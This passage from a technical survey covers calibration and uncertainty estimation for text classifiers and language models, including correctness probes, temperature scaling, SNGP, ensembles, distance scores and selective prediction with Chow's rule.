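The equations apply only to the messages used for fitting. If there are more features than messages, some set of weights can almost always separate the right labels from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the 1s and 0s are random. The log loss then has no minimum, so the weights grow without limit and nearly every output approaches 0 or 1 (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*). A similar problem arises if an engineer fits a label probe to the messages used for fine-tuning, because the probe can separate those far more cleanly than new ones.

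More data reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Bai and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the features follow independent bell curves and the true probabilities come from a logistic formula with weights $w^*$. The fitted weights $\hat{w}$ differ from the true ones in length and, by an angle $\theta$, in direction. When the probe reports a probability with log-odds $s$, the true probability is on average

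$$E_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot s + \|w^*\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $Z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted ones are 10% too long, and $\cos\theta$ is 0.95. A reported probability of 0.90 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.85.

The overconfidence appears at every confidence above 0.5. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, it is roughly proportional to $d/n$ when that ratio is small. For 768 features, going from 8,000 to 80,000 labelled messages would cut it to about a tenth. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) also finds that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident on average, although its probabilities still reflect much of the uncertainty due to limited data.

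The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss leaves the first equation unchanged, as long as the penalty doesn't apply to the constant, but the second becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,h_{ij} = -\lambda w_j$$

Multiplying by $w_j$ and adding up over all features gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)(w \cdot h_i) = -\lambda\|w\|^2$$

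The right-hand side is negative, so on the messages used for fitting, the probe's probabilities are too low where its score is high and too high where its score is low. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence the probe would otherwise show on new messages. If the penalty is too strong, every probability moves towards the average accuracy. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty generally reduces calibration error in their setting, but that the best strength for calibration may not be the best for accuracy.

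Stopping the training early has a similar effect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trains correctness probes with log loss for a model that answers forecasting questions. It keeps the version of each probe that does best on validation data and uses its probabilities without temperature scaling. Another option is to use fewer features. Dakhmouche and colleagues kept the 100 most informative, and Kale compressed the hidden states before fitting the probes.

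### Probes on language-model judges

The most detailed study of calibration with probes concerns language models that act as judges. Such a judge reads a question and two answers, reasons in writing, and picks the better answer. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a correctness probe to the judge's hidden state at the last token, using 4,000 verdicts whose correctness they could check. They trained the probe to minimize the Brier score, which makes it a linear regression, and clipped its output to the range 0 to 1.

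The comparison methods were the judge's confidence as stated in words and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority. The table gives the ECE for Llama 70B. PPE Correctness, which supplied part of the training data, contains answers to questions in maths, science, coding and similar subjects. The probe was not trained on the other two test sets.

| Test set | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Majority share | Probe |
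|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60–75%, depending on subject | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

On PPE Correctness, the probe had the lowest ECE for all six judges of conventional design, but on RewardBench it had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all six. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to the probe's cautious estimates and to the easier questions in RewardBench. The judges tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, and on an easy test, high confidence is close to their actual accuracy. A judge that always stated 0.85 would have an ECE of 0.04 on RewardBench and 0.21 on JudgeBench, although its confidence would be equally uninformative on both.

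The conditions for the best fit partly explain why the probe is underconfident on RewardBench. Linear regression satisfies the same two equations as logistic regression, so the probe's average output on its training verdicts is close to the judge's accuracy on them, about two thirds. If the hidden states only partly reflect how much easier RewardBench is, the probe's average output there will stay below the judge's accuracy of 89%.

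The choice of loss also mattered. When Radharapu and colleagues trained the Llama 70B probe on log loss instead, its ECE on PPE Correctness was 0.150, compared with 0.037 for the Brier score in the same experiment. On RewardBench the order was reversed, with 0.065 for log loss and 0.120 for the Brier score. This pattern would be expected if the probe trained on log loss was overconfident. The hidden states of Llama 70B have 8,192 features, about twice the number of training verdicts, so the probe may have been able to separate the training data perfectly. Log loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, whereas squared error has a finite target.

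The probe ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581, against 0.580 for stated confidence, and for Qwen 32B it was 0.712, against 0.692. If a business sent the least certain fifth of the verdicts to a stronger judge, the probe would therefore be only slightly better than stated confidence at selecting them.

The calibration comparison also favours the probe, because the probe learned from 4,000 labelled verdicts and the other methods used none. Platt scaling could have used the same labels to correct the stated confidence.

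### Unfamiliar questions

Xi and colleagues did test corrected versions of stated confidence. They fitted a logistic regression on answers to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it unchanged to three other question sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
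| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Isotonic regression on the stated confidence matched the probe on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.013. On the other three datasets, its ECE averaged 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. Platt scaling did no better than isotonic regression. In this experiment, the main advantage of using hidden states was that the calibration carried over to new questions.

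The EntityQuestions result also shows that accuracy can change greatly without worsening a probe's calibration. Accuracy fell by 46 points but ECE stayed the same, presumably because the hidden states distinguish questions the model can answer from those it cannot. The probe was much worse at ranking several sampled answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 on questions where some samples were right and others wrong. This matters little for deferral, which requires comparing different messages.

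Calibration carries over less well between kinds of task. When Xi and colleagues applied the probe to maths problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Kale found that predictors fitted to hidden states in one domain, such as factual recall, did substantially worse in another, such as mathematics. Probes also miss errors that a model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, when Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer in all four orderings of the options, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67. A linear probe also doesn't automatically become less confident far from its training data, but Gaussian process layers address this problem.

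Fitting a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. In the running example, the company has that access for the RoBERTa model on its own hardware but not for Claude, which returns only text. Xi and colleagues describe a workaround for model owners who want to offer their model through a text interface. They replaced the confidences stated in the model's sampled answers with the probe's scores, then fine-tuned the corresponding base model on the edited answers. On the three unfamiliar question sets, the average ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

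### What the representation adds to the logits

The logits of a fine-tuned classifier are a linear function of its last representation. A function of the representation can therefore reproduce any correction of the logits, including temperature scaling, and can also use information that the final layer discards. Whether this helps depends on how much of the discarded information relates to errors and whether there are enough labels to learn that relationship.

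Dakhmouche and colleagues' MMLU experiment is a fairly direct test, because choosing among options A to D is four-label classification. They compared softmax confidence, before and after isotonic regression, with a penalised logistic regression on hidden states at the answer token.

| Model | ECE, softmax | ECE, softmax after isotonic | ECE, probe | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
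| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.196 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

After isotonic regression, the softmax confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for every model. Applying isotonic regression to the probe too narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the hidden states were not necessary for calibration on familiar data. They barely improved ranking for Llama and Ministral but raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.65 to 0.83. Qwen3's softmax confidence was also the worst calibrated of the four. Its released versions tend to give nearly every label they predict a probability close to 1, so the order of the confidences may carry little information.

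Subramani and colleagues found a similar split between calibration and decision quality in a task where a model must call software tools correctly. They measured decision quality with a score that gives $1 - \tau$ for accepting a right answer and $\tau$ for withholding a wrong one, where $\tau$ is the confidence required for acceptance. They divided the total by the highest possible total and averaged the result over all values of $\tau$. For Qwen3-30B, calibration error was 0.025 with Platt scaling, 0.021 with isotonic regression, and between 0.025 and 0.063 with the probes on hidden states. But the probes scored 0.84 to 0.87 for decision quality, against 0.79 and 0.80 for Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

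Their reliability diagrams suggest this is because histogram-style corrections moved most output probabilities close to the average accuracy, whereas probes spread their confidences over a much wider range. The clustered probabilities were well calibrated but of little use for deciding which answers to accept. With one model, probes on hidden states did better with 25 labelled examples than two histogram-style corrections did with 1,000. On a summarisation task, however, all the methods scored about 0.78 for decision quality.

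The evidence for ordinary text classifiers is thinner and less favourable. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) sorts inputs into clusters by their representations and corrects the confidence separately in each cluster. This worked well on tabular data and images, but it did worse on film reviews (IMDB) and texts labelled by emotion than methods that group inputs by confidence alone.

The paper suggests that errors in these tasks depend mostly on how ambiguous the text is, which the output confidence already reflects, and that text representations do not form clusters with different reliability. This would fit the results of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who found no grouping loss on familiar topics. However, clustering is a crude way to use a representation, and a regression on all the features might find differences in reliability that clustering misses.

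Few studies compare probes directly with temperature scaling. Radharapu and colleagues do so for ranking but not for calibration. On JudgeBench, the temperature-scaled output probability of Llama 70B had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance, against 0.581 for the probe. However, the judges in that study write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so their output probability may carry little information about correctness. None of these studies compares temperature scaling with logistic regression on the hidden states of a fine-tuned encoder such as RoBERTa.

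A business can compare temperature scaling with a penalised correctness probe on its own messages with little effort. It would fit both to the same calibration set, including the network's original confidence among the probe's features, and compare their AUROC and Brier scores on other labelled messages. If the probe's AUROC is no higher, temperature scaling is the simpler choice because it has only one number to fit.

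## Confidence that falls with distance from the training data

Temperature scaling and correctness probes both learn from labelled messages, so they have no data on kinds of message missing from the labelled set. Other methods measure how far a message is from the training data and lower the confidence as that distance grows.

### Ambiguous messages and unfamiliar ones

"It still hasn't come" could be about a parcel or a refund. A good classifier splits its probability between the two, and a thousand more training messages with the same wording would not remove the ambiguity. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. "My new drone won't pair with the app" is clear, but if the business sold only clothes until last week, its training data contain nothing similar. The uncertainty is then epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and labelled examples of drone problems would reduce it.

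Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that this division is a modelling convention. It depends on what information the classifier receives, as does the irreducible part of the Brier score. They add that correcting the scores after training does not make a classifier sensitive to novel inputs.

Liu and colleagues derive what the probabilities should be when some messages may be unfamiliar. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that message $x$ comes from the same source as the training data, and let $K$ be the number of labels. The prediction that does best in the worst case is

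$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose a classifier for four intents gives "lost card" a probability of 0.9, and the chance that the message is of a familiar kind is 0.6. The confidence should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.64, where 0.25 comes from an even split among the four intents. This result holds for the Brier score, log loss and a broad family of similar scores. It is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that the correct label of an unfamiliar message could be whichever one gives the classifier the worst score. That can be too cautious when an unfamiliar message resembles known ones. For a message about a lost gift card that resembles the known ones about lost bank cards, "lost card" is a better guess than an even split.

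A classifier needs an estimate of $\pi(x)$ to use the formula. Liu and colleagues therefore require distance awareness, which means that some measure of the classifier's uncertainty must rise steadily with the message's average distance from the training messages. The distance has to reflect meaning, since "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund" differ by a single word but mean opposite things.

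### Why a linear layer stays confident

An ordinary output layer is not distance-aware. With two labels, the difference between its logits is proportional to the distance between a message's representation and the decision boundary, where both labels have a probability of 0.5. Confidence therefore rises as the representation moves away from the boundary, even if it also moves away from all the training data.

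Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the training messages lie near (1, 0) for one label and (−1, 0) for the other. The fitted logit difference is twice the first number. A message at (1, 0) gets a confidence of 0.88, and one at (5, 0), far beyond any training message, gets more than 0.999. A message at (1, 10) is even further from the training data but still gets 0.88, because it is as close to the boundary between the labels as (1, 0) is. BERT rescales its vectors at every layer, which limits how far a representation can lie from the origin, but an unfamiliar text can still fall well inside one label's region.

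### Uncertain output weights

The last-layer Laplace approximation is a small repair that leaves the trained network as it is. Training produces one set of output weights, although other sets would fit the data almost as well. The approximation describes all the plausible sets by a bell curve centred on the trained weights. For two labels, the covariance $\Sigma$ of that curve satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i h_i^\top$$

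where $h_i$ is the representation of training message $i$ and $p_i$ is its predicted probability. The identity matrix $I$ describes the uncertainty before training, when every weight has a variance of 1. Each training message then makes the weights more certain in the direction of its own representation. A new message with representation $h$ has a mean logit $m = w \cdot h + b$ with variance

$$v = h^\top \Sigma\, h$$

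This variance is small if the training messages had similar representations. To get a probability, a program can sample logits from a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, apply the softmax to each and average the results. A formula gives nearly the same answer without sampling:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

A mean logit of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 if the variance σ² is zero. If the variance is 8, the logit is divided by √(1 + πσ²/8), or about 2.04, which shrinks it to 1.47 and lowers the confidence to about 0.81. The average probability falls because the probability curve is nearly flat at the top. Raising the logit by one standard deviation, 2.83, adds only 0.04 to the probability, while lowering it by the same amount subtracts 0.41. The square root acts as a temperature that differs from message to message.

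In the example with two-number representations, suppose the first weight has a variance of 0.5 after training. The second number was always close to zero in training, so the variance of its weight stays at 1.

| Representation | Confidence, ordinary layer | Confidence, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| (5, 0) | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| (1, 10) | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The repair works well for the message at (1, 10), which lies in a direction the training data never covered, but does little for the one at (5, 0). In that direction the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so the confidence rises toward a ceiling of 0.99 instead of falling with distance. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the method is also limited because it treats the representation as certain, although the layers that compute it learned from limited data too.

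### SNGP

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) removes that ceiling by changing the features the output layer uses. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* for uses including chatbots. A weather chatbot, for example, may receive messages on any subject and must recognise when none of its functions applies.

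A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from an input's similarity to known examples. SNGP measures the similarity of two messages by $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their representations. The similarity is 1 for identical representations, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. An exact Gaussian process would need the similarity of every pair of training messages. For 20,000 messages, that is a table with 400 million entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of messages.

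SNGP avoids this with random cosine features. The program draws a matrix $W$ from a standard bell curve and a vector $b$ of shifts between 0 and $2\pi$, then keeps both fixed. It turns each representation into $D$ new features:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2a}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b)$$

The features encode how similar two messages are. Multiplying the two messages' corresponding features and adding up the products gives approximately $a\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the messages and $a$ is an adjustable amplitude. The products add up for nearby messages, because their cosines agree, and cancel for distant ones, because their cosines are unrelated. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 features, so the table to invert has only 1,024 rows.

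The output layer multiplies these features by trained weights to get a mean logit for each label. The program trains the weights with the rest of the network, as in ordinary fine-tuning. During the last pass through the data, it also builds the matrix $\Sigma$ of the Laplace approximation, with $\phi(h_i)$ in place of $h_i$. The variance of a new message's logit is $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$.

Suppose the amplitude is 8 and the training data contain 100 messages with the same representation, each with a predicted probability of 0.8. A new message with that representation has a variance of 8/(1 + 100 × 0.16 × 8), or 0.06, so a mean logit of 3 still gives a confidence of 0.95. A message that resembles nothing in the training data has a variance of 8. Its mean logit will usually be well below 3, because the mean approaches zero as similarity to the training messages falls. With this variance, a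 mean of 1 gives a confidence of 0.62, and a mean of zero gives 0.5. In the two-number example, the message at (5, 0) is 4 away from the nearest training messages. Its similarity to them is only 0.0003, so its confidence falls to about 0.5.

The variance reflects only distances between representations. During fine-tuning, a network can discard any difference between texts that does not help it to tell the training labels apart. It may therefore give the drone message almost the same representation as a message about a missing parcel, a problem known as feature collapse. Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this. Each block of a transformer adds a correction to its input:

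$$h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l)$$

If the correction can change the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of that distance, the block multiplies the distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. After 12 blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$, two texts are between 0.28 and 3.1 times as far apart as they were originally. After every training step, the program limits $\alpha$ by estimating the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scaling the matrix down if that factor exceeds a limit.

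The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 12 blocks could shrink a distance to less than a thousandth of its original size, and with $\alpha$ above 1 there is no lower bound. *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods (*probly*, 2026), sets the limit for image networks at 6. Liu and colleagues tune the limit on validation data, because a strict one would keep the blocks from learning much.

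*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that spectral normalisation also helps by restraining the weights, as other forms of regularisation do. In its main benchmark, the uncertainty from a variant of SNGP had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the excess error due to limited knowledge, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features.

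*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) describes a weakness that the random features introduce. With enough training data, the variance goes to zero everywhere, even far from the data, because the output layer has only 1,024 weights per label and a large enough dataset determines all of them precisely. An exact Gaussian process does not have this problem.

### The test on customer intents

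The main evidence for SNGP on text comes from CLINC150, the benchmark of short requests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on the 150 intents only. They measured accuracy on requests for those intents, then added out-of-scope requests to measure calibration and detection. The AUROC here measures how well the model separates out-of-scope requests from in-scope ones, rather than wrong labels from right ones. The results are averages over ten training runs, and the times come from the 2020 paper.

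| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, out-of-scope | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10 ms |
| Spectral normalisation alone | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process layer alone | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17 ms |
| Ensemble of ten BERTs | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84 ms |

SNGP cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from about 10% to 3%, with no loss of accuracy. Used alone, each of its two parts improved detection but made calibration worse, and the Gaussian process layer tripled the ECE. That layer depends on distances between representations, so feature collapse could explain the poor result. But in the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the Gaussian process layer alone had an ECE of 0.017, the same as full SNGP.

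The evidence that SNGP improves calibration is weaker than the evidence that it improves detection. Ordinary BERT already had a low ECE, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling. The 2022 paper describes fitting the amplitude on held-out data, which has much the same effect as fitting a temperature, so SNGP may have had an advantage over ordinary BERT. Rescaling all the variances by the same factor hardly changes how inputs rank by uncertainty, so it is unlikely to explain the higher AUROC.

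How well SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs also depends on the data. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and tested them on 60 others, SNGP raised the AUROC only from 0.640 to 0.672. The CLINC experiment is several years old and used a base model from 2018, so it shows what SNGP can add to a small encoder rather than what the best current systems achieve.

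### Ensembles

An ensemble detects unfamiliar messages through disagreement. Engineers fine-tune several copies of the network from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The copies mostly agree on familiar messages, but on an unfamiliar one, three copies might give "lost card" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.75. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strength of ensembles to the variety of solutions that separate training runs reach, whereas SNGP and the Laplace approximation cover only the area around a single solution.

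They call ensembles the standard against which researchers judge other methods, but note that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated and that adding networks beyond about five helps little. Since every network has an ordinary output layer, all of them can be confidently wrong far from the training data. On CLINC150, the ensemble of ten was about as good as SNGP at calibration and detection and one point more accurate, but took five times as long. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks did better still, with an ECE of 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.973.

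An alternative to the ensemble is to run one network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off, as was done with the small model at Amazon. This requires training and storing only one network instead of ten, but on CLINC150, ten such runs per request took as long as the ensemble. They gave an AUROC of 0.938.

For the online business, running ten copies of RoBERTa one after another would take about 24 milliseconds per message, a small fraction of the time that a call to Claude takes. An ensemble could therefore save time overall even if it avoided only a small share of unnecessary calls.

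### Distance scores for a finished classifier

A program can also measure the distance directly and leave the classifier unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance from a representation $h$ to the average representation $\mu$ of a group of training messages is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the training representations. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions in which the training messages vary little. Suppose the first of two features has a standard deviation of 2 and the second one of 0.5, and the features are uncorrelated. A message 2 units from the average along the first feature has a distance of 1, while a message 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4.

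*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this score in a filter that protects a language model from harmful requests. The filter averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer, computes the distance to the average safe and average unsafe requests, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. For 768 features, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, so a few hundred messages are too few to estimate it without simplification. In deeper networks, *TrustMix* (2026) got a better signal by averaging the distances from several intermediate layers than by using the last layer alone.

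The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new message to the closest training message, or to, say, the tenth closest. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the program has to store and search every training representation.

Neither score is a probability, so an engineer must set a threshold or combine the score with the classifier's confidence, which carries different information. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep deterministic uncertainty, a method that uses the two separately. It fits bell curves to the representations to detect unfamiliar inputs and uses the spread of the softmax probabilities to detect ambiguous ones. They caution that the reliability of all such single-network methods depends on the network's architecture and training.

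Distance remains a useful signal for short customer requests. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) converts requests into vectors with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and draws boundaries around clusters of known intents. With a quarter of the CLINC150 intents known and the rest treated as out-of-scope, it detected out-of-scope requests with an F1 score of 0.95. On 77 banking intents, the score was 0.94. These scores overstate the method's performance because most of the test requests were out-of-scope. If three quarters of them were, a program that rejected every request would score 0.86. The method also used some out-of-scope examples to set one of its parameters.

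### Large language models

Applied to a large language model, these methods measure how much a text differs from a chosen reference set, which may have little to do with whether the model can handle the text. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) adds Gaussian-process uncertainty to the internal activations of LLaMA-3.2-3B without retraining it. The experiment treats Wikipedia articles as familiar and a collection of other web pages as unfamiliar. The paper acknowledges that LLaMA had probably trained on similar web pages, so they were unfamiliar only relative to the texts used to fit the Gaussian process.

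Researchers have also applied methods based on uncertain weights to LoRA, which fine-tunes a frozen model by adding small trainable matrices. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), the last-layer Laplace approximation and temperature scaling both lowered the ECE of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, but neither matched a method that learns a distribution over the LoRA matrices. The Laplace approximation assumes that training used the same penalty on large weights as the approximation does. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) found that adding such a penalty during fine-tuning improved calibration.

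Even methods designed to estimate uncertainty can fail far from the training data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested one such method, C-LoRA, on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for its own. The model was trained on OpenBookQA's science questions and then answered questions from other sources.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
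| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 0.065 |
| ARC, easy | 85.5% | 0.056 |
| ARC, challenging | 81.6% | 0.071 |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 0.265 |
| Physics | 40.4% | 0.303 |

The model stayed calibrated on the ARC questions, where it was about as accurate as on its own test set. In chemistry and physics, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points, and its confidence did not fall nearly enough to match.

Distance scores have done worse at detecting wrong or unsupported answers from language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks and three models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The Mahalanobis distance and a version that takes a background corpus into account were both among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The probability of the generated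 answer, which needs no reference set, was a strong baseline. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer is still typical of the model's output, so its representation need not be unusual. A distance score can also miss a text classifier's error when the mislabeled message closely resembles the training data.

Harmful texts are also often close to harmless ones. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), the nearest-neighbour score on text embeddings had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84 on six toxicity benchmarks. But at the threshold with a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was between 81% and 94%, so the threshold hardly separated the two groups. On six other benchmarks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.54, so it mostly ranked the texts in the wrong order.

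In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) investigated how a distance can rank texts backwards. He used nine features to summarise how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, then measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of normal texts. For hate speech, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than chance. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain relevant information.

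This happened because the groups differed in spread. A group's mean squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus the spread of its members around that centre. Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, while hate speech has a centre at a squared distance of 4 and a spread of 4. The hate speech then has a mean squared distance of 8, compared with 9 for the normal texts, so it looks more normal than they do. When Saghir artificially gave the two groups equal spread, the AUROC for hate speech rose to 0.545, but the same adjustment made spam detection worse.

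Most evaluations did not show a reversal. The distance worked for spam and for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, with AUROCs of about 0.8. In ten other evaluations, it was better than chance in five and inconclusive in the rest. Some apparent successes came from text length alone. A different score's AUROC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. A business that tests a distance score on its own inbox should make the same comparison, because using a score that only picks out long messages would send the large model many messages that the small one can already classify.

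## Abstaining when confidence is low

Once a classifier attaches a confidence to each message, the business has to decide how high that confidence must be before the system acts on the label. Answering above a threshold and abstaining below it is called selective prediction. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers called it classification with a reject option. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the term selective classification and described its central trade-off, in which a classifier can usually lower its error rate by answering less often.

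Two quantities describe a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of messages the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those messages:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\hat{y} \ne y \mid c \ge \tau)$$

### The risk–coverage curve

The table lists ten invented predictions in order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk that result from setting the threshold at that row's confidence. The last column gives what the risk would be if the classifier had ranked all seven correct predictions above the three wrong ones.

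| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.71 | right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
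| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve rises overall but falls in places, so a stricter threshold can give a higher risk. At a threshold of 0.90, the classifier answers four messages with a risk of 25%, while at 0.71 it answers seven with a risk of 14%. With thousands of messages, the curve is much smoother.

The average of the selective risks summarises the whole curve, and lower is better. It is 0.153 here, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ranking and 0.30 for a random one. The average also depends on accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can score better even if its confidence is worse at picking out errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore compares each classifier with a perfect ranking of its own predictions and calls the difference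 the selective classification gap. In the table, this gap is 14 percentage points at 70% coverage and zero at 90%.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Chow derived the best rule for known costs and analysed the resulting trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a misrouted message costs the business $5 and having a member of staff read a message costs $1. If a label has a chance $q$ of being right, acting on it costs $5(1-q)$ dollars on average. Abstaining is cheaper when this is more than one dollar, that is, when the chance of error is above 20%. In general, Chow's rule is to abstain when

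$$1 - q > \frac{\text{cost of abstaining}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

Acting on a label with a 0.86 chance of being right costs 70 cents on average, so the system should use the label. Acting on one with a 0.71 chance costs $1.45, so a person should read the message instead. The rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, but the cost of deferring to a large model also depends on that model's errors.

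The rule depends only on which side of the threshold $q$ is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same cost ratio of 0.2, where chances of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Miscalibration therefore costs money only when it moves a confidence across the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the classifier gave 60 labels a confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them were right. With a threshold of 0.8, this overconfidence doesn't change any decisions. But if an error costs $10, the threshold is 0.9, and the system still acts on all 60 labels. The nine errors cost $90, while staff could have read all 60 messages for $60.

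*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help the classifier described earlier, which gives every label a confidence of 0.8 although 90% of its "duplicate charge" labels and 70% of its "lost card" labels are right. They could accept only the "duplicate charge" labels, whereas any single threshold accepts both kinds of label or neither.

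Businesses often can't put a price on errors. They may instead set a maximum risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both problems have the same kind of solution as the version with a price on errors. The system should answer the messages with the lowest chance of error and abstain on the rest, choosing at random among messages exactly at the boundary. For this, a confidence score only has to rank the messages correctly by their chance of error.

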